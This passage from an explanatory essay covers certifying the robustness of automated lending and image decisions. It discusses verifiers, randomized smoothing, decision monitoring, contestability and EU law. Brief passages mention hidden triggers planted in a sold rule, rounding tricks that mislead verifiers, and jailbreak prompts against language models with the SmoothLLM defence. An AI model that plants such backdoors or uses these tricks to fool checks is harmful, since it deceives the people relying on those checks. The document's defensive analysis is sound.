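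Later research covers harder images and deeper networks. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained with recent methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network classifies 83.5% of unchanged test images correctly, and the verifier can certify a correct answer for 66.0% when each colour value may change by up to 2 of its 255 levels. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy on unchanged images falls to 57.2%, and the share certified for that range is 35.5%. A lender that wants protection against larger changes may therefore have to accept more mistakes on ordinary applications.

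A wider network classifies 85.4% of unchanged images correctly, but the verifier certifies only 60.3% when pixel values may change by 2 levels. Part of that gap comes from the verifier, which ran out of time on 14.3% of the images despite a limit of 1,000 seconds each, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The true share of robust decisions is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrow one, so these results don't show which is more robust.

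### Rules and training methods with a built-in check

Some learning methods return rules whose robustness a much simpler test can confirm. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) studies halfspaces, rules that approve an application when a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. When no halfspace fits the data perfectly, the fastest known method for matching the accuracy of the best one returns a more complicated rule based on a polynomial. Very small changes may flip that rule's decision on a large share of inputs.

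Their algorithm adds two steps to make the polynomial rule robust. It first restricts the search to polynomials whose decisions rarely change under random noise. It then changes the resulting rule's decision at any point where noise would usually change it. Certificates based on random noise use a similar idea. The final rule is about as accurate as the best halfspace, and its decisions are robust except on a share of inputs roughly proportional to the size of the permitted changes to the input.

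The rule also comes with a verifier. Given any rule and an input x, the verifier always rejects if some input within a fixed distance of x gets a different decision. If the rule came from the algorithm, the verifier accepts most inputs. It can do this because it first checks that the rule has the form the algorithm produces, and rejects any rule that doesn't. In general, a company that sells a bank its lending rule could hide a trigger in it that no efficient test would reveal, even with the rule's full description. With this verifier, the bank wouldn't have to trust the company about the rule's robustness, though it would still have to trust the company about its accuracy.

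This guarantee assumes that every problem with a fast randomised algorithm also has a fast deterministic one, which computer scientists widely believe but haven't proved. Lange and Vasilyan don't need this assumption if the bank does part of the construction itself and accepts a small chance that the verifier is unsound. The running time is a bigger obstacle, because it grows roughly as the number of inputs raised to the power 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is around 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so the result is theoretical for now.

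A lender may also want to know whether a decision depends on mistakes in the training data. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) show how to certify that a decision tree's decision does not, in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*. A decision tree sorts cases by simple tests, such as whether a score is above 3, and returns the most common decision among the training cases with the same results. The decision on x is robust if every permitted version of the training data produces a tree that gives x the same decision.

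If discrimination may have affected the records of up to 1% of 1,000 women, there are more than 10²³ possible versions of the data, too many to test one by one. Meyer and colleagues instead run the learning algorithm once, with ranges in place of numbers. In their hiring example, the decision tree splits applicants at a score of 3. The employer accepted four of the five people in the data with higher scores. If the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant, the true acceptance rate for this group is between 0.8 and 1. The whole range is above one half, so the verifier certifies that the tree accepts a new applicant with a score of 7.

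If the range had included one half, the verifier would have abstained. It never reports a violation, because its ranges may include values that no permitted version of the data produces. Meyer and colleagues also found that on some datasets the verifier could certify a larger share of decisions for some demographic groups than for others. A lender that releases certified decisions immediately and sends the rest to staff would then make some groups wait longer.

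### What a certificate doesn't guarantee

A certificate covers only the perturbation set it was computed for. The approval at (1, 0.3) is robust to changes of up to 0.2 in both measurements, but not to changes of up to 0.4. If both measurements may change by up to r, the lowest score is 2(0.3 − r) for r up to 0.35, so the approval is robust exactly when r is below 0.3. A lender who tells an applicant that a decision is "certified" should also say which changes the certificate covers. A certificate for changes of up to 0.2, for instance, doesn't cover an applicant who corrects two errors of 0.2 that together change one measurement by 0.4.

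A certificate also doesn't show that the decision is correct. A network that refuses every applicant is robust at every input, and a verifier can quickly certify all its refusals. Even in a useful network, an unjust refusal may be far from any decision boundary, which makes it robust but still wrong. This is why researchers who train verifiable networks report how many decisions are both correct and certified.

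The proofs above use exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. Suppose a network adds the numbers 0.2, 10⁸ and −10⁸ to get its score. The exact sum is 0.2, so the lender approves. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.2 + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, and subtracting 10⁸ leaves 0, so the lender refuses. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, it gets 0.2 and the lender approves. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme numbers, but someone who wants to mislead a verifier can insert them. The attacks in *No Soundness in the Real World* rely on the same kind of rounding difference.

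The verifier also rounds, but its limits stay valid if it always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers claim that its results allow for rounding in this way when it runs on an ordinary processor. PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition. Rounding this way makes only the verifier's own calculations safe. To cover the deployed network, the network's developers also need a limit on how far its score can be from the exact one, and they should certify an approval only if the lowest score is above that limit.

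The competition's organisers had to decide what counts as a violation when rounding affects the result. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier rules allowed small deviations from the stated property, so one tool could prove the property while another got credit for finding a violation of a slightly loosened version. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the permitted ranges, and the judges run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that certified the property. The organisers acknowledge that no such rule can settle cases very close to a boundary, because the judges' own run also rounds.

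A lender could reduce its dependence on the verifier by asking for a proof that a separate program can check. Branch and bound produces most of what such a proof needs. For the example with one split, the proof has two parts:

- Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 2x₂. Since x₂ ≥ 0.1, the score is at least 0.2.
- Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the score is x₁ + x₂. Since x₁ ≥ 0.2 and x₂ ≥ 0.1, the score is at least 0.3.

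The checker only has to confirm that the two parts cover all of U(x) and that the arithmetic is right, which it can do using exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier chose the split or whether its code has bugs. A checker like this can also be short enough for its developers to prove it correct. But the proofs can be long, because a verifier that needed a million parts has to supply a million such arguments. The competition doesn't yet require proofs for certified properties, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

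## Certifying one decision by adding random noise

The verifiers described so far analyse a network's weights, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the system, so it works on systems of any size or design. However, its certificate applies to a new system built from the original, and has a small chance of being wrong.

Let f be the lender's original system. The new system, g, adds random noise to every number in an application x and returns the decision f would give most often over all possible noise. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centered at 0, with standard deviation s, so about two thirds of the values fall between −s and s.

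Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far g's decision extends around x. Suppose f gives one decision on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is above one half. Then g gives that decision to every application whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = s Φ⁻¹(p).

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so with p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16. If the lender measures income in units of $10,000, g's decision is then robust to any change in income of less than about $11,600.

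### Why the theorem holds for every system

If a changed application x′ is at distance r from x, the noisy copies of x and x′ follow distributions of the same shape with centres r apart. We know only that f approves at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, and we want to find the smallest share of the noisy copies of x′ that it could approve.

That share is smallest when f approves the points that are most likely to come from the first cloud rather than the second. With Gaussian noise, the relative likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction from x to x′, so the worst possible f approves everything on x's side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and refuses everything beyond it. For the approved side to contain a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must be at distance R = s Φ⁻¹(p) from x. If x′ is closer than R, more than half of its cloud is on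 the approved side, so g approves x′. Any other f with the same p approves at least as much of the second cloud, so the theorem needs no assumptions about f.

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, f must approve at least 63% of the copies at a distance of 1. At a distance of 1.5, the guaranteed share is 25%, so g might refuse. Cohen and colleagues use the same worst case to show that nobody can improve the formula without knowing something about f besides p.

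For a system with a single threshold, the formula gives the exact answer. Suppose f approves incomes of $30,000 or more and s is $5,000. An income of $45,000 is three standard deviations above the threshold, so f approves 99.87% of the noisy copies and R is $15,000, the distance to the threshold.

### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can calculate the share p exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

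1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent decision as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit p on the candidate's true frequency, by a method that sets the limit too high with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius s Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

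If f approves 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, p is about 0.989, and with s = 0.5 the radius is just under 1.15.

Even if f approves every copy, p stays below 1, because f might refuse rare copies that the sample missed. With n runs and an error rate of α, the lower limit is then α^(1/n). For 100,000 runs and an error rate of 0.001 this is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. A system that approves everyone is robust to changes of any size, yet this procedure can't certify it beyond 1.9. Extra runs raise the cap very slowly:

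| Runs of f | Largest possible radius with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

The error rate of 0.001 applies to each attempt at a certificate, so a bank that runs the procedure on a million applications may issue up to about 1,000 invalid certificates without knowing which they are. If it repeats the procedure on one application until it gets a certificate, the chance of error for that application is higher than 0.001.

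The lender also has to estimate g's decision when it isn't certifying anything, but this takes far fewer runs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to classify each image using 100 noisy copies. Their method abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

The guarantee does not rule out these abstentions. Near the edge of the certified radius, g's decision stays the same, but f's decisions on the noisy copies may be almost evenly split. Someone could choose a small change that makes the lender's estimate abstain, which might turn an approval into a referral to staff. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading decision keeps a clear margin.

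### Why this doesn't contradict Rice's theorem

Smoothing doesn't settle whether f itself is robust, which is the question Rice's theorem is about. Suppose f approves every application except those with an income of exactly $45,000. It isn't robust at that income, but after Gaussian noise is added, the income has zero probability of being exactly $45,000, so g approves everyone. A correct certificate for g can be false for f, so the lender must use g for its real decisions if the certificate is to cover them.

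Smoothing replaces the original system f with a new system g, whose robustness follows from its construction. However abruptly f's decisions change, the share of noisy copies of x that f approves changes only gradually as x moves, so a large majority at x is still a majority at nearby inputs. The new system can still have decision boundaries, and the procedure abstains close to them.

The procedure needs only 100,100 runs of f, all of which must stop. If f might run forever, the lender can set a time limit and count a timeout as a refusal. The theorem then applies to the time-limited version of f. A finite number of runs can thus support a guarantee about infinitely many applications, although running f couldn't provide such a guarantee for f itself.

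Accepting a chance of error wouldn't be enough, because Rice's theorem also rules out a randomised verifier that always stops and, for every program, usually gives the right answer. The procedure must also be able to abstain, even though it only makes claims about g.

To see why, suppose a system approves all incomes up to $45,000. For higher incomes, it simulates a machine M for one step per extra dollar, approves if M has halted, and refuses otherwise. If we make many noisy copies of an income of $45,000, the system approves exactly half of them if M runs forever, and slightly more than half if M ever halts. No algorithm can decide for every M whether the system approves a majority. The sampling procedure almost always abstains when the split is even, and usually abstains when M halts only after a very long time.

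### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Noise hides details that f may depend on. If f approves only incomes between $44,500 and $45,500, noise with a standard deviation of $5,000 leaves an income of $45,000 inside that band only 8% of the time, so g refuses everyone. A larger s gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more detail.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, measured this loss for an image classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. They compared several methods that use a second network to remove noise before classification. The best accuracy on unchanged images was 70% with s = 1, 60% with s = 1.5 and 48% with s = 2. With only 250 test images, differences of a few points between methods could be chance, but the fall from 88.6% is far too large for that.

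Unless a second network removes the noise from the copies, f usually needs training on noisy examples. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy drops sharply without this training. A bank that buys a finished lending system can still apply the theorem, but it may get very small radii or frequent abstentions.

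Better training has recovered some of the loss. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a network to give matching results on clean and noisy versions of an image. The table shows the share of ImageNet test images that each method classified correctly and certified at a given radius.

| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 |
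|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 33% |

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 of their 255 levels each. Even with the newer network, about half of the images have no certified correct answer at that radius.

### Runs per decision

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE* that 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours at that speed on one graphics processor. Lei and colleagues' network takes 101 seconds for 100,000 runs on a newer processor. They also timed a method that cleans each noisy copy in several steps and then takes a vote. It took 52 minutes per image with only 10,000 copies.

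A lender with a small network may be able to run it 100,000 times quickly and cheaply. But if a language model takes one second per decision, 100,000 runs one after another take about 28 hours.

Several methods published in 2026 replace most of these runs with a prediction. Park and colleagues train a second network to estimate, in a single run, how often f would give its leading decision under noise, and subtract a safety margin calculated from separate test cases. Their certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from 10,000 runs. However, their main comparison uses a confidence level of 75%, so up to a quarter of the estimated limits could be too high. Because the preparation takes so much computation, the method saves time only after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 decisions.

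*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a test that takes little compute, with a threshold set so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs pass even though the perturbation has changed their decision. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, this reduced the runs per image from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 were for choosing the decision. It certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. Since the 5% limit applies to all inputs, not just certified ones, up to about 9% of the certificates could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The measured error was 2.3% of inputs.

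This is much weaker than an error rate of 0.001 for each application. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that errors can exceed 5% within rare classes, and a lender could similarly have a low average error while issuing many invalid certificates to one group of applicants. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants resemble those in the test cases, which may stop being true after a recession. The faster test is safer as a first filter. Running full smoothing whenever that test fails certifies more decisions, but it takes 829 runs per image on average and does not correct any errors made by the first filter.

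Lin and colleagues avoid most runs of the network by treating it as approximately linear near x and calculating how noise would affect its output. On small devices, their method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. They argue that their certificates are valid, but their sampling limit applies to the approximate distribution of decisions. If the network's output bends sharply near x, the approximation may be poor and the certified radius too large.

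For large image classifiers, ordinary smoothing still compares well with deterministic certificates. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it certified a correct answer for 56% of images, while the best deterministic method that Zargarbashi and colleagues list reached 41%. However, the two methods use different networks, and the deterministic one needs only one run and has no sampling error.

### Small changes to many inputs

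A Euclidean radius gives weak protection when every input can change a little. If all d inputs change by t, the Euclidean distance is t√d, so a radius of R guarantees robustness only up to changes of R/√d in each input, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes.

For a lender with 25 inputs, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of 0.23 in every input at once. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of one level in every value. Colour values in a stored image change by whole levels, so this radius doesn't cover a change of one level in all of them.

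The two kinds of certificate are closer on smaller images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, and a radius of 0.5 covers changes of 2 levels in each. Lei and colleagues certified a correct answer for 61.4% of test images at this radius, compared with 66.0% for the deterministic verifier described earlier. Changes of 8 levels would need a radius of about 1.74, and their rate had already fallen to 39.2% at a radius of 1.0.

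Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest change to every input that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends this limit to every smoothing method that uses only the frequency of the correct decision. Methods that gather more information about f can certify larger changes, but one mentioned in the paper is 100 times slower.

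Larger images partly compensate because they stay recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger s. A lender can't count on this, since adding fields to an application form doesn't necessarily make the existing ones less sensitive to noise.

### Text and language models

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, because a model reads tokens from a fixed list with no values in between. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason to redesign smoothing for text. One alternative is to delete words at random.

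Suppose g deletes each word of an applicant's text with probability 0.9 and returns f's most frequent decision on what remains. If someone inserts a word, the noise deletes it 90% of the time, and the remaining words are then distributed as before. If f approves at least 99% of the noisy copies of the original text, it must approve at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, of the noisy copies of the changed text. After k insertions, the guaranteed share is 0.9ᵏ × 0.99, which stays above one half for up to six inserted words. The guarantee holds for any words in any positions, but f must decide from about a tenth of the text.

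Zargarbashi and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a small language model, after training it to sort news articles into four topics. Ordinary smoothing certified a correct topic for 84.7% of articles against one inserted token, 60.3% against three and 14.5% against five. An applicant who adds a sentence about religion inserts more than five tokens, so these certificates wouldn't cover the change.

*CluCERT* (2025) describes noise that masks some words and replaces them with words of similar meaning. This keeps more of the text readable, but it also makes the guarantee depend on how the method chooses similar words, much as a perturbation set for text depends on the model that measures similarity.

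If a language model also reads numbers, the lender can add noise to those alone. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for a model that detects attacks on computer networks, using 200 runs for each certificate. Under test attacks, the system's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to the small number of runs, which allows only a cautious limit. But the attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger ones might have narrowed the gap.

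Some methods for language models rely on assumptions that the theorem for Gaussian noise doesn't need. SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. It changes random characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with at least a stated probability once k characters change, and uses known attacks to estimate how quickly success rates fall. A new kind of attack might not follow the same pattern.

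Smoothing also needs outputs that can be counted. A lender can ask a language model for a single word, *approve* or *refuse*, and take the most common answer, but 10,000 written explanations may all be different. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most defences for text-generating models offer no guarantees, and that early work on certifying such models covers only simple cases such as character substitution. A lender could therefore certify the model's one-word decision without any guarantee that its stated reasons would stay the same.

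## Monitoring decisions in use, contesting them and meeting legal duties

A lender may be unable to certify a system's decisions because the system is too large for a verifier and too slow to run thousands of times per application. The lender can still record the decisions and check whether similar applicants received different ones. A program that does this while the system is in use is called a monitor.

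### Checking the record of decisions

After each new application x, the monitor looks for an earlier application in U(x) that received a different decision. If it finds one, it raises an alarm and shows the pair. This check is decidable for any lending system, even one that could simulate an arbitrary machine, because the record is finite and the monitor never has to predict what the system will do. It only needs a way to test whether one application is in another's perturbation set.

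Gupta and colleagues prove that a system that is robust at every input never causes an alarm, so any alarm proves that the system has a violation. They also prove that a system without alarms may still not be robust, so the absence of alarms proves nothing about future applications.

A record without alarms can also be very weak evidence that a system is robust. Suppose a lender has received 1,000 applications, each with a different text, and U(x) allows only a one-dollar change in income. Because the texts differ, no two applications count as similar, so the monitor can't raise an alarm however erratic the system is. A lender that reports no alarms should also report how many similar pairs the monitor compared.

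Someone also has to judge each alarm. If the lender approves applicants with incomes of $30,000 or more, two applicants with $29,999 and $30,000 will cause an alarm even though the system is working as intended. Gupta and colleagues see it as an advantage of monitoring that such a boundary matters only when real applicants are close to it. They suggest that human experts examine the pairs the monitor finds.

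### Searching for similar applications

Gupta and colleagues turn monitoring into fixed-radius nearest neighbour search, the standard problem of finding all stored points within a distance ε of a new point. They define the distance between two recorded decisions as the distance between the applications if the outcomes differ, and as infinite if they are the same. Every earlier decision within ε of the new one is then part of a violation.

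The simplest method compares the new application with every earlier one. With 25 fields and a million earlier applications, this takes up to 25 million number comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. An index that groups nearby applications can make the search faster, but most indexes have to be rebuilt when new data arrives. The tool Clemont therefore rebuilds its index only occasionally and checks the applications that have arrived since then one by one.

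Clemont also offers a new method for cases where two applications count as similar if every field differs by at most ε. It divides each field's range into intervals of width ε. If ε is $1,000, an income of $45,200 is in the interval from $45,000 to $46,000, and any income within $1,000 of it must be in that interval or one next to it. So the monitor only has to compare applications whose intervals are the same or adjacent in every field. Several processors can share the work by checking different fields, since two applications must be close in all of them to count as similar.

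The searches are exact, so the monitor finds every violation in the record and raises no false alarms under the chosen definition of similarity. On a data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, Gupta and colleagues found no violations in one baseline network's decisions and a violation rate of 2.9% in another's. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, the rates for two baseline networks were 1.8% and 55.4%. Monitoring these data sets took at most a few milliseconds per decision on a laptop.

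They also monitored image classifiers, after deliberately altering some of the images. Training for robustness reduced the number of violations but didn't eliminate them. For ImageNet pictures with about 150,000 values each, one type of index took 37.7 seconds per picture with a single process and 0.62 seconds with 16. Because the monitor doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, it can handle networks with over 350 million parameters.

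Whether a monitor raises an alarm depends on how it defines similarity. When the researchers distorted images more severely, the violation rate usually fell. They suspect that the similarity model no longer placed the distorted image near the original, so the monitor stopped comparing the two. A lender that monitors free text could miss a violation in the same way if its similarity model places two equivalent explanations too far apart.

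### What a nearby approval proves

A refused applicant may learn that the system would have approved a slightly different application, which researchers call a counterfactual. If the counterfactual is in U(x), it and the original application form a violation.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove what follows from such a pair. They call a decision correct if it is the one that the lender's own policy requires, given the applicant's true probability of repaying. For example, a lender may want to approve everyone whose data implies a probability above 50%. The theorem makes two assumptions:

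- The distance between the application and the counterfactual is less than ε.
- The correct decision is the same for both.

If a system gives different decisions to an applicant and to a hypothetical applicant within ε of them, and the correct decision is the same for both, the system must be wrong about one of them. It therefore makes an error somewhere within ε of the applicant. For instance, if a lender refuses an applicant with an income of $45,000 but would approve the same applicant at $45,001, and the extra dollar makes no difference to the correct decision, then either the refusal or the hypothetical approval is wrong.

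The theorem doesn't show which of the two decisions is wrong. In an example adapted from a counterexample in the paper, each loan applicant has a score x between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying. The lender wants to approve applicants whose probability is above 0.5, but its model estimates the probability as 2x for scores below 0.5. It refuses an applicant with a score of 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, and would approve one with a score of 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. Both should be refused, so the refused applicant has found a real error, but correcting it wouldn't get her the loan.

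In the German loan data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that their model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382, although a larger loan is normally harder to repay. They had deliberately let the model fit its training data too closely, and its accuracy was only 68%, compared with about 70% for approving everyone.

The assumption that both applications deserve the same decision can also be wrong. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old whose application is otherwise identical, because only the adult can legally take out the loan. But if the lender has stated that a certain change should never affect a decision, it has accepted the assumption for that change. A published perturbation set can therefore be useful to applicants even if nobody has proved the system robust.

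### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 versions of its model that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and 40 approve the applicant while 60 reject her. At least 40 versions are wrong about her, whatever the correct decision is.

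They treat this as a lower limit on the probability that the lender's decision is wrong. But the limit applies only to a version chosen at random before anyone knows its decision. Once the chosen version has refused her, it belongs to a group of 60 versions that are either all correct or all wrong, and the theorem doesn't establish which. The disagreement is still a good reason for a person to review the case.

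An error in the data is stronger evidence against a decision. If the bank recorded an applicant's income as $25,000 instead of $45,000, it can run the system again with the correct figure. If the system then approves the application, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without questioning its own model. A certificate can help an applicant decide whether to pursue a correction. If a refusal is certified to stay the same for any change in income of up to $1,000, correcting a $500 error in the recorded income won't reverse it.

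An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the system never considered, such as a contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should use all available evidence, and offer a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are accurate. This result holds for a lender that approves whenever repayment is more likely than not, but it can fail for one that requires a higher probability of repayment.

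Suppose a lender approves only applicants with at least a 90% probability of repaying, and every applicant appears to have a probability of 92%. It approves them all and is wrong about the 8% who don't repay. New evidence then shows that half have a probability of 99% and half 85%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 43% of applicants. Refusing them may still save it money, because a default costs much more than a missed customer. So the number of wrong decisions isn't always the right standard for judging new evidence.

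### Whether counterfactuals help people contest decisions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider a decision contestable if there is enough evidence to start a review, even if there is not enough to overturn the decision. A nearby approval can be enough because it shows a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal. Much of their apparent disagreement with Huang and Grote comes from this difference.

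Discrimination is a separate ground for contesting a refusal. Huang and Grote think an applicant can demand that the lender revoke the decision if changing only her religion would have led to an approval, even if some smaller change would also have been enough. She doesn't have to show that the lender misjudged her probability of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds, but don't analyze those grounds.

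Huang and Grote are nevertheless pessimistic about counterfactual explanations as companies usually provide them. Many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and the lender can choose which to disclose. It might tell the applicant that an extra $2,000 of income would have changed the decision, without mentioning that removing a sentence about religion would also have changed it.

Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. In one of their examples, a job applicant would still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. With five yes-or-no attributes, there are 31 combinations of changes to test. Some errors are easier to find without counterfactuals. If a bank has recorded a customer's debts incorrectly, showing her the record is simpler than hoping a counterfactual will reveal the mistake.

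They propose letting applicants test a limited number of changes they choose, with help from a case worker who knows the system. The limit is needed because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But a limit of 20 queries wouldn't cover all 31 combinations, so an applicant may still miss the one that matters. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such limited access, so the two papers agree on much in practice.

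### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person then has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

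In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to meet their payment obligations. It ruled that calculating such a score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because the lender formally makes the final decision.

In the case behind the Court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

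That is a counterfactual explanation, and a lender can make it more informative by adding a certificate. The explanation "We would have approved an income $1,500 higher" identifies one change that would have reversed the refusal. The certificate "No increase of less than $1,200 would have been enough" needs a proof, and it covers infinitely many changes if income can be any number. The ruling doesn't require the lender to provide such a certificate.

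Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR could also give people a right to test alternative inputs and to learn how much the results of equally good models differ in their case. They rely partly on Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, which calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. The two rulings don't settle whether courts will accept this interpretation.

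The EU AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifetime and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This is broader than the robustness discussed so far and includes problems such as a failing component, for which the Act suggests backup systems. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail.

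Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The credit-scoring duties, including Article 15, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, also due to apply from that date. Since it covers only high-risk systems, it is less clear whether applicants can already rely on it.

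None of these provisions requires a proof that every decision is robust. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which leaves room to consider what a system does and how much harm an error could cause, so a lender could comply through good tests, monitoring and human review. The lender can't answer a complaint about poor robustness by citing Rice's theorem, because the law doesn't require the universal verifier that the theorem rules out.

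ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international standards, gives more technical guidance on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select and use formal methods to prove robustness properties. The series is voluntary, and neither part sets a minimum level of robustness for all networks. A developer can follow Part 2 and find that a network lacks the robustness property being checked.

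### A computability argument about the AI Act

In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) argue that digital computers may be unable to satisfy some legal requirements, such as transparency and a right to explanation. They take trustworthiness to mean that a system's results are verifiably correct. They study problems whose inputs are real numbers with infinitely many digits, which a program can read to any precision but never completely.

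Suppose a lender wants to approve debt-to-income ratios up to 0.4 and refuse all higher ones. For an applicant whose ratio is exactly 0.4, the program reads 0.4, 0.40, 0.400 and so on. If it approves after some number of digits, it will also approve an applicant whose ratio starts with the same digits but is slightly above 0.4. If it keeps reading until the digits rule out a higher ratio, it will never answer. So no program can apply this rule correctly to every real number.

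This result holds when the inputs fill a whole interval, as in the example. Boche and colleagues state it for any two classes with no gap between them, which is slightly too broad. If no applicant could have a ratio of exactly 0.4, there would still be no gap between approvals and refusals, but a program could read digits of the ratio until it was clear which side of 0.4 it was on.

Their theorem about training is that for any learning algorithm and any number of examples, there is a network that the algorithm can't recover. The weights it returns are far from those of every network that computes the same function as the original. This is less serious for lenders than it sounds, because the proof uses networks whose outputs are almost identical although their weights are far apart. An algorithm could therefore return the wrong weights and still give every applicant nearly the right score.

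Both problems disappear when the numbers are rounded. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, a program can store the correct decision for each in a table. Boche and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can recover any network with whole-number weights from suitable examples. But their proof encodes all the weights in a single example, so whoever prepares that example must already know the network. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training data would be enough.

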